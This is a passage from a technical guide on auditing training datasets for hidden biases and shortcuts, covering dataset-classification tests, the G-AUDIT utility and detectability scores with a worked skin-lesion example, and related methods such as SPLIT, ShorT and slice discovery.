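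The classifiers were then tested on computer-generated textures that showed nothing recognizable. At 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, they assigned 75–83% of the textures to DataComp. At 640 × 640 pixels, a size more common in CC, they assigned 49–57% to CC. The classifiers had clearly learned to use resolution, but the experiment doesn't show how much they relied on it when a real photograph also contained other clues.

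In another experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 × 224, the size the classifiers used. Accuracy fell to 68–72%. Shrinking and enlarging the images blurs traces of their original size but also destroys real detail, so resolution may not account for the whole drop. Liu and He had reduced images to 64 × 64 pixels and still obtained 78.4%, using 100 times as many training images.

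The third experiment used residual images, made by shrinking each image, enlarging it again and subtracting the original to leave only what resizing had changed. Classifiers trained on these residual images scored 88–89%, higher than those trained on the originals. But resizing mainly removes fine detail, including the edges of objects, so the residual images may contain some content as well as traces of resolution.

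Each experiment has a weakness, but together they are strong evidence that resolution contributes a lot. Liu and He had tried to rule out such superficial cues by blurring the images, adding noise and changing the colors, and accuracy had stayed above 75%, but those changes don't necessarily remove the traces of resizing.

Image models also retain information that people can't see. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined the representations of 47 pretrained vision models. For some models, a linear classifier could recover the amount of file compression, sharpening or resizing from the representations with more than 80% accuracy. Models trained to match images with text retained the most of this information, and self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, generally retained the least.

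### Clustering as an alternative

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose clustering images by content instead of training a classifier to predict which dataset each image came from. They use DINOv2, a self-supervised model trained to give similar representations to differently cropped, resized and recolored versions of the same photograph. An algorithm sorts the representations into three groups without using any information about where the images came from. The researchers then match each group to a dataset, choosing the pairing that gives the highest accuracy.

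| Method, all using DINOv2 | Three web collections (chance is 33.3%) | Original against artificially sharpened enlargements (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on dataset labels | 85.7% | 95.4% |
| Linear classifier on frozen representations | 66.9% | 76.6% |
| Clustering without dataset labels | 47.0% | 50.0% |

The last column is a control. The researchers enlarged DataComp images with a model that adds plausible detail, then tested whether each method could distinguish the enlarged versions from the originals. Because the content was the same, a method that measured only content should have scored 50%. Clustering did, but both supervised methods detected the difference in resolution.

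The control also reveals a weakness in clustering, which detected none of the information that let a linear classifier score 76.6% on the frozen representations. Clustering finds the largest groups in the data, such as people, products and landscapes, so it can miss smaller differences in content just as it missed the difference in resolution. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried every number of clusters from two to ten, and the match to the three datasets stayed weak and didn't steadily improve. This makes a few large hidden categories unlikely, but many small differences could remain.

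The 47.0% result is almost 14 points above chance, although they describe it as near chance. It is more useful as a low estimate of how well content alone separates the datasets. The correctly clustered images had distinct themes: people and indoor scenes in CC, commercial pictures in DataComp, and outdoor views in YFCC. Zeng and colleagues had found similar themes in YFCC and DataComp by other methods. Their 64–66% accuracy on captions is also hard to explain by resolution alone, though a captioning model might describe small or blurred images differently.

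The evidence therefore still supports the claim that large image collections differ in content, but the 84.7% figure probably overstates how much. Saleknia and Sabokrou limit their conclusion to natural images from the web. They warn that clustering may not work for medical images, for which there may be no model as suitable as DINOv2.

A difference in resolution or camera can be as serious as a difference in content. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed ImageNet photographs, varying how closely the compression setting was linked to the type of object. The closer the link, the more the trained network's predictions depended on compression, and with a strong link the network became less accurate on ordinary photographs. When they assigned the settings at random, the network's representations contained almost no information about them. A network trained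 on the invented dataset could similarly come to depend on Clinic B's camera.

### What researchers found in text

Formatting in text can play a role similar to that of resolution in images. Mansour and Heckel compared C4, the web collection that Dodge and colleagues had studied, with FineWeb and RefinedWeb. All three come from the same public archive of web pages, and their builders used similar filters. A language model with 160 million parameters identified the right dataset for 74.8% of the texts, compared with 33.3% by chance. When the choice was only between C4 and FineWeb, the model was right 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

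When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and extra spaces from C4 and FineWeb, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two datasets apart fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. A classifier that received only word counts scored 63.5%. They also asked a language model to rewrite the texts without changing their content or length, and accuracy was 79.5%, falling to 66.0% when they told the model to avoid formatting as well. Formatting is a large part of the difference, but vocabulary and content matter too.

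The classifier also affects the result. With less training data than in the main experiment, the same 160-million-parameter model reached 73% accuracy on C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, and a far larger model reached 82%. Accuracies are hard to compare unless the auditor reports the classifier and the number of training examples for each.

Before running the test, Suh and Chang searched their chatbot conversations for text that obviously revealed which dataset they came from. More than a quarter of the conversations in one dataset contained placeholders for people's names, and half of those in another had similar tags. They deleted these markers and hid the chatbots' replies. Their classifier still reached 53.3% accuracy on seven datasets, where chance would give 14.3%. On three of the datasets, restoring the markers raised accuracy from 72.5% to 78.7%, and showing the replies raised it to 94.2%.

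They also selected conversations so that pairs of datasets matched in topic, purpose, length and the way users followed up. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points and stayed between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% by chance. Two datasets can therefore have the same proportions of every recorded category and still differ considerably.

### Does a detectable difference predict worse transfer?

Mansour and Heckel trained a separate language model on each of seven web datasets and measured its perplexity on all seven. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. This table compares the model trained on C4 with the models trained on the other datasets.

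| Test dataset | Accuracy in telling it from C4 | Perplexity of model trained on C4 | Perplexity of model trained on the test dataset | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DolmaCC | 69.4% | 33.0 | 31.9 | 3% |
| FineWeb | 87.4% | 39.2 | 34.4 | 14% |
| RefinedWeb | 90.7% | 46.1 | 35.1 | 31% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 92.9% | 31.4 | 23.7 | 32% |
| RedPajama-V2 | 95.6% | 34.8 | 26.7 | 30% |
| DCLM | 98.9% | 54.8 | 32.3 | 70% |

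For the model trained on C4, the penalty was generally larger on datasets that were easier to distinguish from C4. The pattern was weaker for the model trained on FineWeb. DolmaCC was easier to distinguish from FineWeb than FineWeb-Edu was (83% against 78%), but the penalty was 3% on DolmaCC and 22% on FineWeb-Edu.

The penalty also depends on the direction of transfer. Moving from C4 to DCLM raised perplexity by 70%, but the reverse raised it by 35%. Dataset classification gives the same accuracy in both directions, so it can't show which dataset would make the better source.

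Suh and Chang found a similar correlation for models that imitate chatbot users. The easier two datasets were to tell apart, the more performance dropped when a model trained on one was tested on the other. These results make the test a reasonable way to rank candidate source datasets before training on any of them, but they don't justify a fixed threshold. Neither study measured whether a model became worse for particular groups of people.

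Mixing sources reduced the drop in performance from training on one dataset and testing on another. Mansour and Heckel trained another model on equal parts of all seven datasets, keeping the total amount of text the same. On each dataset, only the model trained on that dataset alone did better. The mixed model also had the lowest perplexity on two outside benchmarks.

Differences between datasets can persist in the output of models trained on them. Mansour and Heckel generated text with three language models, each trained on a different web dataset. A classifier trained only on the original datasets traced 89.15% of this text to the right dataset, almost the same as its 89.76% on original text. This makes it possible to estimate a model's mixture of training sources when its developers haven't disclosed it. Zeng and colleagues trained an image generator on each of their three collections,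 and a classifier identified the source of 77.6% of the generated images. A source dataset that includes generated examples may therefore carry the biases of data the auditor has never seen.

### Four collections of chest X-rays

Medical datasets can remain easy to tell apart even after careful preparation. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) compared four public collections of chest X-rays, three from the United States and one from Spain. They took 100,000 images from each, saved them in the same format and size, and kept each patient's images in either the training set or the test set. They also cropped the images to the lungs and covered the upper corners, where hospital markings often appear.

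The best network still identified the collection for 99.3% of the images, against 25% by chance. With the images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, it scored 93.7%. Shuffling the pixels reduced accuracy to 62.5%, so local texture contained much of the information.

The network scored 88.6% on outlines of the organs alone and 86.6% on filled-in maps of them. These results don't fit well with Dack and Dai's view that the differences are mainly in brightness and texture and that organ shape is largely irrelevant. The patients or the way staff framed the images may have differed, since background made up 40% of the average image in one American collection and 30% in the Spanish one. However, a computer model drew the outlines, so differences in image quality could have affected their shape.

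The result means that a model trained on all four collections could easily learn which one an image came from, and use that information if disease rates differed between them, as in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. A diagnostic model trained on one collection would not necessarily fail on another.

### Controls an auditor should run

The first control is to split one dataset at random into two pretend datasets and run the whole test on them. Liu and He did this with three random samples from YFCC. The network could memorize up to 100% of its training images, but it scored only about 33% on held-out images, the level expected by chance. A higher score would suggest a fault in the test, such as duplicates shared between training and test images. With medical data, assigning whole patients to each pretend dataset allows the control to also catch a classifier that recognizes patients.

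Repeating the split several times shows how much the result varies by chance. Suh and Chang also used random halves to judge how much conversations differed in purpose. Two of their datasets initially differed by 13.05 percentage points in total variation distance. After they selected conversations that were equally hard for the classifier to place, the distance fell to 1.57 points, close to the 1.27 points between random halves of one dataset.

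For images, the auditor should convert all files to the same size, format and compression setting. The X-ray results show that this may not be enough, since conversion can't undo earlier processing. The auditor can also train a classifier on only the width, height and file size of the original images, which takes little compute. If this classifier separates the datasets well, the auditor can repeat the main test on images that had the same original size in both datasets. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that resolution explained much of the difference.

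For text, the equivalent is to delete dataset-specific markers, line breaks, list symbols and extra spaces. A classifier given only the length of each text can show whether length alone distinguishes the datasets. In Suh and Chang's three-way test, a classifier using only the number of messages and words was 38.8% accurate, against 33.3% by chance, so length did little to distinguish the datasets.

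Running the test on captions or lists of objects gives a better idea of whether the content differs. Looking at the examples the classifier places most confidently also helps, and is how Torralba and Efros noticed the side views and racing cars. The auditor should report the accuracy both with and without these controls, because developers may train on the original files, which still contain the superficial cues.

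## Testing recorded attributes as shortcuts

A classifier that can tell two datasets apart doesn't show whether a model would use the difference to predict the label. To investigate that before training, an auditor can test each recorded attribute separately. An attribute such as the camera or the patient's age can become a shortcut only if it is associated with the label in the dataset and a model can recover it from the input.

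Ink marks on skin can meet both conditions. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a model that learned to associate clinicians' skin markings with malignant lesions and produced 40% more false positives on images that showed them. If clinicians had marked harmless lesions just as often, the ink would have been visible but useless for prediction. A patient's insurer might be associated with the diagnosis but leave no trace in the photograph, so an image model couldn't use it.

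An attribute that is only weakly associated with the label can still be a problem if it is easy to detect. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes experiments that varied how well a feature predicted the label and, separately, how easily a network could extract it. Deep networks relied more on easily extracted features than an ideal classifier would, sometimes favoring them over better predictors.

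G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, measures both conditions without training a model for the task. Drenkow and colleagues call the attribute's association with the label its utility, and the ease of recovering it from the input its detectability. They released the method in 2025, and *npj Digital Medicine* has since published it, according to ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026). G-AUDIT extends an earlier method for images, which *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) tested on artificial shortcuts.

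### Calculating utility

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label. For a yes-or-no label, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of positive labels. The uncertainty is highest, at 1 bit, when half the labels are positive. In the invented skin-lesion dataset, the figures are:

| Images | Malignant | Uncertainty about the diagnosis |
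|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 20% | 0.722 bits |
| Clinic A (8,000) | 10% | 0.469 bits |
| Clinic B (2,000) | 60% | 0.971 bits |

Given the clinic, the average uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.469 + 0.2 × 0.971 = 0.569 bits. Knowing the clinic therefore removes about 0.15 of the original 0.72 bits, or 21%. In the population the model will serve, 20% of lesions are malignant at each clinic, so knowing the clinic does not reduce the uncertainty.

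Raw mutual information is biased toward attributes with many values. Each patient in the invented dataset has one image, so a patient number identifies the diagnosis exactly and removes all 0.72 bits of uncertainty, although it would be useless for a new patient. G-AUDIT corrects for the information that an attribute with as many categories would appear to give by chance, and rescales the result so that attributes are easier to compare. The patient number's utility then falls to zero, while the clinic's is about 0.21.

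Low values on this scale can still matter. If half the images in a dataset are malignant, half carry some marker, and the marker agrees with the diagnosis 63% of the time, the marker's utility is only about 0.05.

Calculating utility requires a table of labels and attributes but no model training. Filter methods for feature selection often use the same calculation to rank input variables.

### Measuring detectability

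To measure detectability, the auditor trains an attribute predictor, a model that predicts the attribute from the input. The auditor splits the dataset into several parts, typically three, trains a predictor on all but one, and uses it to predict the attribute for the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every example a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.

Detectability is the mutual information between the predicted and the true attribute, again rescaled. A value of 0 means the predictions contain no information about the attribute, and 1 means the model can recover it completely. Continuous attributes need to be grouped first. For skin images, Drenkow and colleagues grouped ages into five-year bands.

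The label can make an attribute look detectable when it isn't. Suppose the two clinics in the invented dataset used identical cameras, and their images showed no visible trace of the clinic. A model that recognized malignancy perfectly could still predict clinic B for every malignant image and clinic A for every benign one. It would be right 84% of the time, compared with 80% for always predicting clinic A, and its AUC for identifying the clinic would be 0.75.

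Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this with what they called an invisible artifact. They left the images unchanged and randomly assigned a made-up attribute, more often to malignant cases than to benign ones. When the association was strong enough, models predicted the attribute well above chance. After the researchers controlled for the diagnosis, the attribute no longer appeared detectable.

G-AUDIT controls for the label by training a separate attribute predictor on the examples with each label. In the invented dataset, one predictor would learn to identify the clinic from malignant images only and another from benign images only, so recognizing cancer would no longer help either predictor.

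Separating the data by label is appropriate when the label affects the input, as a disease affects the appearance of skin. It can mislead when the input helps determine the label. Suppose injury and disease are unrelated among hospital patients but both can cause death. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had the disease, so looking only at deaths creates an association between injury and disease. Statisticians call death a collider because both causes lead to it. In such cases, Drenkow and colleagues measure detectability without separating the data by label. If it is unclear whether the label affects the input or the input affects the label, an auditor can measure detectability both ways.

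Separating the labels can also hide a shortcut. If all the malignant images came from clinic B and all the benign ones from clinic A, each predictor would be trained on images from only one clinic and could not learn to tell the clinics apart. The detectability score could not reveal the shortcut, even though the clinic would identify the diagnosis perfectly. The COVID-19 dataset that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt came close to this, with positive and negative X-rays from different sources. An auditor should investigate any attribute with extremely high utility, whatever its detectability, ideally by collecting examples of the missing combinations of attribute and label.

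### Checking whether the scores could be chance

G-AUDIT uses the bootstrap to calculate 95% confidence intervals for both scores. The auditor draws examples at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the score. Doing this many times shows how much the score would vary between samples. If the auditor reuses the same attribute predictions each time, the interval leaves out the variation from retraining the predictor. Bootstrapping also can't correct a bias in how the original examples were collected, since every new sample is drawn from those examples.

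Pavlak and colleagues also used a permutation test that shuffles attribute values among examples with similar labels. This preserves the attribute's association with the label but breaks any further connection with the input. They considered an attribute detectable if its score exceeded 95% of the scores from shuffled data.

The test could detect small amounts of random noise added to skin images. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise was almost perfectly detectable. At 0.01, the detectability score was only 0.05, but the test still detected the noise. At 0.001, the test did not detect it, and the attribute predictor was barely better than guessing.

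Another experiment covered 36 combinations of an artificial attribute and the strength of its association with the diagnosis. The test flagged 32 of them. All four misses involved mild image compression, which had almost no effect on models trained to diagnose cancer.

That experiment is also the best evidence that the scores predict harm. Attributes with higher utility tended to cause larger drops in AUC when the researchers reversed the association in the test images. Among attributes with the same utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger drops, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.80 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). However, the attributes were all artificial and the images came from a single collection, so the correlations might be lower for natural attributes.

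The two scores aren't independent, since detectability fell as utility rose in the same experiment. By contrast, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a related measure, the availability of a shortcut to a network during training, increased with the shortcut's correlation with the label. These findings are compatible because Pavlak and colleagues controlled for the label, and a stronger association between attribute and label leaves less variation in the attribute among examples with the same label. Multiplying the two scores to get a single measure of risk would therefore be a mistake.

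### Estimating the worst-case loss

Neither score measures how much accuracy a model could lose. G-AUDIT estimates the loss with an optional calibration that uses an artificial attribute certain to be detectable. This could be a visible watermark in a fixed position for images, an extra word for text, or an extra column for tables.

At first, the artificial attribute matches the label exactly, so every malignant image has the watermark and no benign image does. The auditor then weakens the association by reversing the attribute for a random share of the examples, and trains a task model at each of several association strengths.

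Each model is tested twice. In one test, the watermark has the same association with the diagnosis as in training. In the other, every benign image has the watermark and no malignant image does. The difference in AUC between the tests estimates the worst-case loss for any real attribute with the same utility.

A model that loses 0.2 AUC could go from scoring the malignant image higher in 90 of every 100 pairs of malignant and benign images to doing so in 70.

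In the invented example, a model that used only the clinic would have an AUC of 0.75 in the dataset and 0.5 in the population, a loss of 0.25. In the worst case, where every malignant lesion came from clinic A and every benign one from clinic B, its AUC would be 0 and the loss 0.75. Few real changes in a hospital's patients would reverse an association so completely, so the worst-case loss isn't a forecast.

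The estimate isn't a strict upper limit either, since it covers one artificial attribute at a time. A model that used several real attributes together could lose more.

### Skin images: year and image size

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin-lesion images, excluding any image with a missing attribute. The task was to distinguish malignant from benign lesions.

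| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The attribute predictors could recover an image's original height and width even after the researchers had resized and cropped all the images to the same dimensions. This fits the evidence from web photographs that resizing leaves traces. Like the year, image size can point to the camera or clinic. For an attribute with a utility of about 0.05, the calibration gave a worst-case loss of about 0.2 AUC.

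The ranking can change when developers combine datasets. Pavlak and colleagues had audited HAM10000, a two-site collection that forms part of ISIC 2019. They set aside age, sex and location on the body as clinically relevant, and ranked image source as the greatest concern, followed by skin color and then by rulers and ink markings. In ISIC 2019, skin color had no measurable association with malignancy, so an audit of one part of a dataset can't replace an audit of the whole.

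ICT&Health describes how such associations arise at two real clinics. One mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general dermatology practice with far fewer cancer cases. They used different cameras, and one regularly put rulers in its photographs to track lesion growth. A model could then use the camera and the ruler to help predict cancer without using the lesion itself.

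### Clinical notes: medical specialty

The text dataset contained 5,201 excerpts from notes at Johns Hopkins Medicine. Each excerpt had a key word, such as "claims", with up to ten words on either side. The models classified each excerpt by whether its wording stigmatized the patient. The three tasks covered doubts about a patient's credibility, descriptions of whether patients followed medical advice, and descriptions of appearance and behavior.

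Medical specialty had higher utility than race or sex in the tasks on following advice and on appearance. A model could learn which specialties used stigmatizing language more often, and then recognize the specialty from the surrounding words. In the credibility task, all three attributes had relatively low utility.

G-AUDIT found sex most detectable in the credibility task, which is consistent with earlier research on the same notes. In that research, sex could be recovered from a trained model's representation only in the credibility task. Because it was unclear whether the text influenced the label or the reverse, Drenkow and colleagues calculated detectability both with and without separating the notes by label, and the results were similar.

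Race and sex could still matter despite these rankings. All the obstetrics and gynecology patients were women, and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black. A model that learned to recognize specialty could therefore treat patients differently by sex or race without detecting either directly. G-AUDIT tests attributes separately, so it can't determine how much of specialty's association with the label overlaps with those of sex and race. A table of label rates for each combination of specialty, sex and race would help, if the groups are large enough.

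### Intensive-care records: treatments and missing values

The third dataset had 34,386 patient records with 40 features, and the task was to predict death in intensive care. Drenkow and colleagues compared detectability with the results of SPLIT, an existing test of whether a trained model's representation contains an attribute. SPLIT freezes the model and trains a new last layer to predict the attribute instead of the original label.

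The attributes that G-AUDIT ranked as most detectable were generally also the easiest to recover from the trained model. Across six kinds of attribute predictor, the rank correlation ranged from 0.75 with XGBoost, which combines many trees, to 0.92 with simple decision trees. Stronger predictors didn't always give rankings closer to SPLIT's, so Drenkow and colleagues suggest using several kinds.

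The correlation supports using detectability to predict what a model will encode, but a model can encode an attribute without using it. Some attributes were also trivial to detect. For example, a missing temperature appeared in the records as a negative number, so any reasonable model could detect it. Many of the most detectable attributes were indicators of missing values like this one. Ventilator use and drugs such as dopamine were also highly detectable.

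For some attributes, the calibration again gave a worst-case loss of up to about 0.2 AUC for an average model, assuming perfect detectability.

### A real medical signal can look like a shortcut

A high score can also come from a real medical signal. Patients on ventilators are usually very ill, so ventilator use may be a sound predictor of death. But it also reflects when a hospital's doctors choose to use one, which may differ elsewhere. Someone who knows the clinical practice has to judge whether the association will hold where the model will be used.

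Age and sex need the same judgment in skin-cancer data. *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy* mentions real differences between men and women in the incidence of some cancers. But a dataset can exaggerate a real association. If the developers took malignant images from elderly hospital patients and benign ones from young volunteers, a model would learn to rely too much on age.

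Experts can't judge from a score alone whether a difference in label rates is plausible. An auditor should also show them the label rate for each value of the attribute, sample images, and an explanation of how staff collected the data. The experts can then compare the rates with outside statistics, such as cancer incidence by age.

### Low scores can hide problems

A utility of zero doesn't mean that a dataset such as ISIC 2019 covers every group adequately. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* reports that darker skin is significantly underrepresented in the ISIC archives and HAM10000. Utility compares label rates, so it can't detect underrepresentation. If only 100 of the 10,000 invented images showed dark skin and 20 of those were malignant, skin color would have a utility of zero because the malignancy rate would match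 the whole dataset's. But 20 malignant cases would be far too few to measure how well a model detects cancer on dark skin.

Utility is also low for a strong shortcut that affects only a small part of the data. If all 100 of those images were malignant, skin color would remove only 0.024 bits of uncertainty, less than a sixth as much as the clinic does. A model could still learn to call every lesion on dark skin malignant. Checking the label rate for each value, as well as the average, would reveal this shortcut.

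Errors in the recorded attributes can also lower scores, because random mistakes usually weaken an attribute's association with both the label and the input. Both skin-image audits used the Fitzpatrick scale for skin color. According to *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, the scale was not designed as a general skin-tone scale, and researchers have questioned its validity and repeatability for checking AI fairness. An auditor can have a second person rate a sample of the images to see how often the ratings agree.

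Detectability can be low because the attribute predictor was too weak. For all seven attributes in ISIC 2019, SPLIT recovered the attribute from the trained cancer model better than the smaller attribute predictors recovered it from the images. The largest gap was for location on the body, where SPLIT had an F1 score of 0.62 and the attribute predictor 0.29. F1 combines the share of guesses for a category that are correct with the share of the category's members that are found, and a perfect score is 1. An auditor who expects developers to use a large model should therefore repeat the detectability test with one of similar size.

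The method also can't test an attribute that nobody recorded, which requires a different kind of search.

### Tests that train the task model first

Running G-AUDIT on ISIC 2019 with seven attributes, three parts and separate predictors for two labels would take 42 training runs. Each run trains a small network for ten passes through its training data, so the audit needs modest compute compared with building a large medical model. The optional calibration needs more compute because it requires several task models.

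Drenkow and colleagues write that a new task needs only new calculations from the existing attribute predictions. This applies when the auditor doesn't separate the labels. An auditor who trains a separate predictor for each label would have to train them again for a different set of labels.

SPLIT takes less computation if a trained model already exists, since it adds only one new last layer for each attribute. But it doesn't measure how strongly an attribute is associated with the label, so it can't distinguish a likely shortcut from an attribute that the model merely encodes. In ISIC 2019, it recovered sex with an F1 of 0.77, the third-highest score, although sex had a utility of only 0.003.

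ShorT, the test in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, comes closer to measuring whether a model uses an attribute. The test varies how strongly the model encodes the attribute and checks whether differences in performance between groups change consistently. It also allows that some of those differences may be biological. ShorT is more informative than SPLIT, but the auditor has to produce and evaluate a series of models for each attribute.

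Several detectors can run together on one model's representations. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit of more than 20 detectors and test 12 of them on artificial data with known shortcuts. Three of the 12 reported a shortcut every time, even when there was none. Counting a shortcut only when at least seven of the 12 reported it removed the false alarms.

On CheXpert chest X-rays, six to eight of 13 detectors flagged a shortcut based on sex, depending on the model. Without the three unreliable detectors, the range was three to five of ten. Auditors should therefore test any detector on data without a shortcut before trusting its warnings. The toolkit needs only the representations and recorded attributes, so it can work on a model whose weights are private.

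OSCAR, from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), also examines a trained model. It is designed to show where in the image the evidence of a shortcut lies, without anyone having to mark suspicious regions beforehand. The resulting map can help an expert distinguish a ruler from the lesion beside it, but it may be harder to interpret for image-wide traces such as compression.

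The most direct test is to change the training data and see whether performance changes. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* describes a procedure that trains a model and tests it on held-out data from the same dataset, then on an independent dataset. If performance drops on the independent dataset, the auditor forms a hypothesis about the cause, modifies the data or the model to remove the suspected bias, and trains again.

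| Test | Main cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| G-AUDIT | Short training runs for each attribute | Whether the dataset offers a likely shortcut |
| G-AUDIT's calibration | A task model for each strength of association | Approximate worst-case loss |
| SPLIT | A trained task model and a new last layer for each attribute | Whether the model encodes the attribute |
| ShorT | A series of task models for each attribute | Whether encoding the attribute affects fairness |
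| ShortKit-ML | A trained model's representations for labeled examples | How many detectors find the attribute in them |
| Modified training data | An independent dataset and new training for each hypothesis | Whether removing the suspected bias changes performance |

For a source dataset that many teams will reuse, it makes sense to run G-AUDIT first and save the more demanding tests for the attributes that experts consider suspicious. A team that has only a finished model can start with SPLIT, but should also calculate utility if it can get the source labels and attributes.

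## Finding biases that nobody recorded

If the invented skin-lesion dataset has no column for rulers, ink marks or lighting, an auditor can't use G-AUDIT to test them as possible shortcuts. To search for unrecorded biases, the auditor usually has to train a small pilot model on the task and see what it learns and where it fails. The auditor can also apply methods designed for finished models to the pilot, before full training starts.

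| Method | What it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a missing attribute | The data and an existing recognition model | Whether an attribute that someone has thought of is skewed |
| Dataset meta-features | Only the data, as a table | Whether the dataset as a whole carries a risk of bias |
| Partial-input baseline | A pilot trained on part of each example | Whether that part gives away the label |
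| Slice discovery | A pilot or finished model and its errors | Which kinds of example the model gets wrong |
| Pixel-level audit | A pilot or finished model, two comparison models and a recorded attribute | Where in an image the model may be using the attribute |

### Searching the data alone

If someone can guess which attribute is missing from a dataset, they can use another model to label it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) does this for a collection of captioned web images that developers use for pretraining. It marks about 277 million people in the images and adds almost 200 million labels for perceived gender and race or ethnicity. Researchers can use these labels to count how often a word such as "criminal" occurs with each group. However, the labeling model's mistakes carry over into the audit, and the approach can't reveal an attribute that nobody thought of.

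In *Assessing the Risk of Discriminatory Bias in Classification Datasets*, Dai, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict how much discrimination a dataset contains. The model's inputs are meta-features, which are numbers that summarize the dataset as a whole. The auditor doesn't have to name the disadvantaged group, and no column has to mark it. The group could be, for example, people whose age and income both fall within certain ranges.

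To train the predictor, Dai and colleagues needed many datasets with known biases, so they made synthetic ones with 2,000 to 20,000 examples and 2 to 50 features. They placed clusters of points around the corners of a many-dimensional cube and assigned each cluster to a class. They then defined a sensitive group with one of two algorithms. The first cuts the data into small blocks and forms the group from scattered blocks. The second sets limits on several features so that the group occupies a single continuous region. They trained the predictor to estimate three fairness scores, which they had extended to continuous features.

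Their 51 meta-features are of four kinds:

| Kind | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 22 | Share of points near the border between classes |
| Information theory | 8 | Average mutual information between a feature and the label |
| Simple classifiers | 7 | Performance of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example |
| Tree shape | 14 | Number of leaves in a decision tree trained on the data |

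The last two kinds require training some models, but these are much simpler than a pilot for images.

Dai and colleagues conclude that such properties can indicate risk with little computation. However, their predictor for one of the three scores, group fairness, relied heavily on the average number of tree leaves per class, which they suggest may stand in for the number of classes. If so, part of the predicted risk comes from the format of the task and has little to do with bias in the data. Removing this meta-feature raised the prediction error by only 1.2%, because other meta-features contained similar information.

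Real datasets may also have biases unlike the synthetic ones. The score can't identify the affected group or tell an unfair difference from a real one. A high score is a good reason to search further, but the audit should continue even if the score is low.

### Training on an input that shouldn't be enough

A partial-input baseline is a pilot model trained on a part of each example that shouldn't be enough to predict the label. In natural language inference, for instance, a model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than chance. If it does better, something in the hypothesis's wording predicts the label, perhaps because annotators often used "not" when they wrote false hypotheses.

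Zech and colleagues ran an extreme version of this test when they sorted their pneumonia X-rays by hospital alone and got a high AUC. Without a record of the hospital, an auditor could have trained a model on the X-rays with the lungs covered and might have seen a similar warning.

*HNC* (2026) reports results on a dataset that tests whether models can tell if a caption matches an image. A language model given only the captions was right 53.1% of the time on the human-annotated test set, compared with 50% by chance, which *HNC* takes as a sign of some bias. With 400 balanced test examples, 53.1% would be only 1.2 standard errors above chance, but with 10,000 it would be 6.2. Either way, a model that relied on wording alone would score only about 3 percentage points above chance.

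In the invented skin-lesion dataset, the auditor could cover every lesion with a box and train a pilot model on the surrounding skin. If the lighting there revealed which clinic took the photo, the model could reach an AUC of 0.75 with every lesion hidden. The boxes should all be the same size, because a mask that followed a lesion's outline would reveal its shape. A dermatologist should also estimate beforehand how well the surrounding skin ought to predict cancer, since signs such as sun damage can be real evidence.

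A score near chance is weaker evidence, because the shortcut may be inside the covered area or depend on both parts of the input. If captions containing "dog" were correct only with bright images, neither the captions nor the images alone would reveal the pattern. Trying several partial inputs, such as borders only, centers only and shuffled pixels, lowers the risk of missing a shortcut.

### Grouping a pilot's errors

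A slice is a subset of the data whose members share some property. Slice discovery uses a model's mistakes to find slices in which the model fails unusually often.

Suppose the invented dataset had no clinic column, and a pilot model had learned to label every image from clinic B malignant. On 2,000 held-back images, it would make about 320 mistakes, missing 160 cancers from clinic A and raising 160 false alarms from clinic B. A clustering algorithm might sort these mistakes into two groups by appearance, and an auditor who looked at the images might notice that the lighting differed between the groups.

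The method works only when some examples break the shortcut. If clinic and diagnosis matched perfectly, the pilot would make no mistakes to cluster. Slice discovery also cannot find a trait that no single example shows.

Most methods convert each example into a representation, cluster the representations, and describe each cluster. Saleknia and Sabokrou's clustering by content is similar, but it is meant for comparing datasets and ignores errors. Domino, a widely used method from 2022, uses CLIP representations and takes errors into account when it forms clusters, so that members tend to share both content and the kind of mistake. *CASPER* (2026) explains that the naming step starts from a large set of candidate phrases and picks those whose representations are most similar to the cluster's.

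### One algorithm, step by step

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model as the pilot. The model first predicts whether the image shows each concept on a list, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The auditor can overwrite a concept and see how the predicted label changes.

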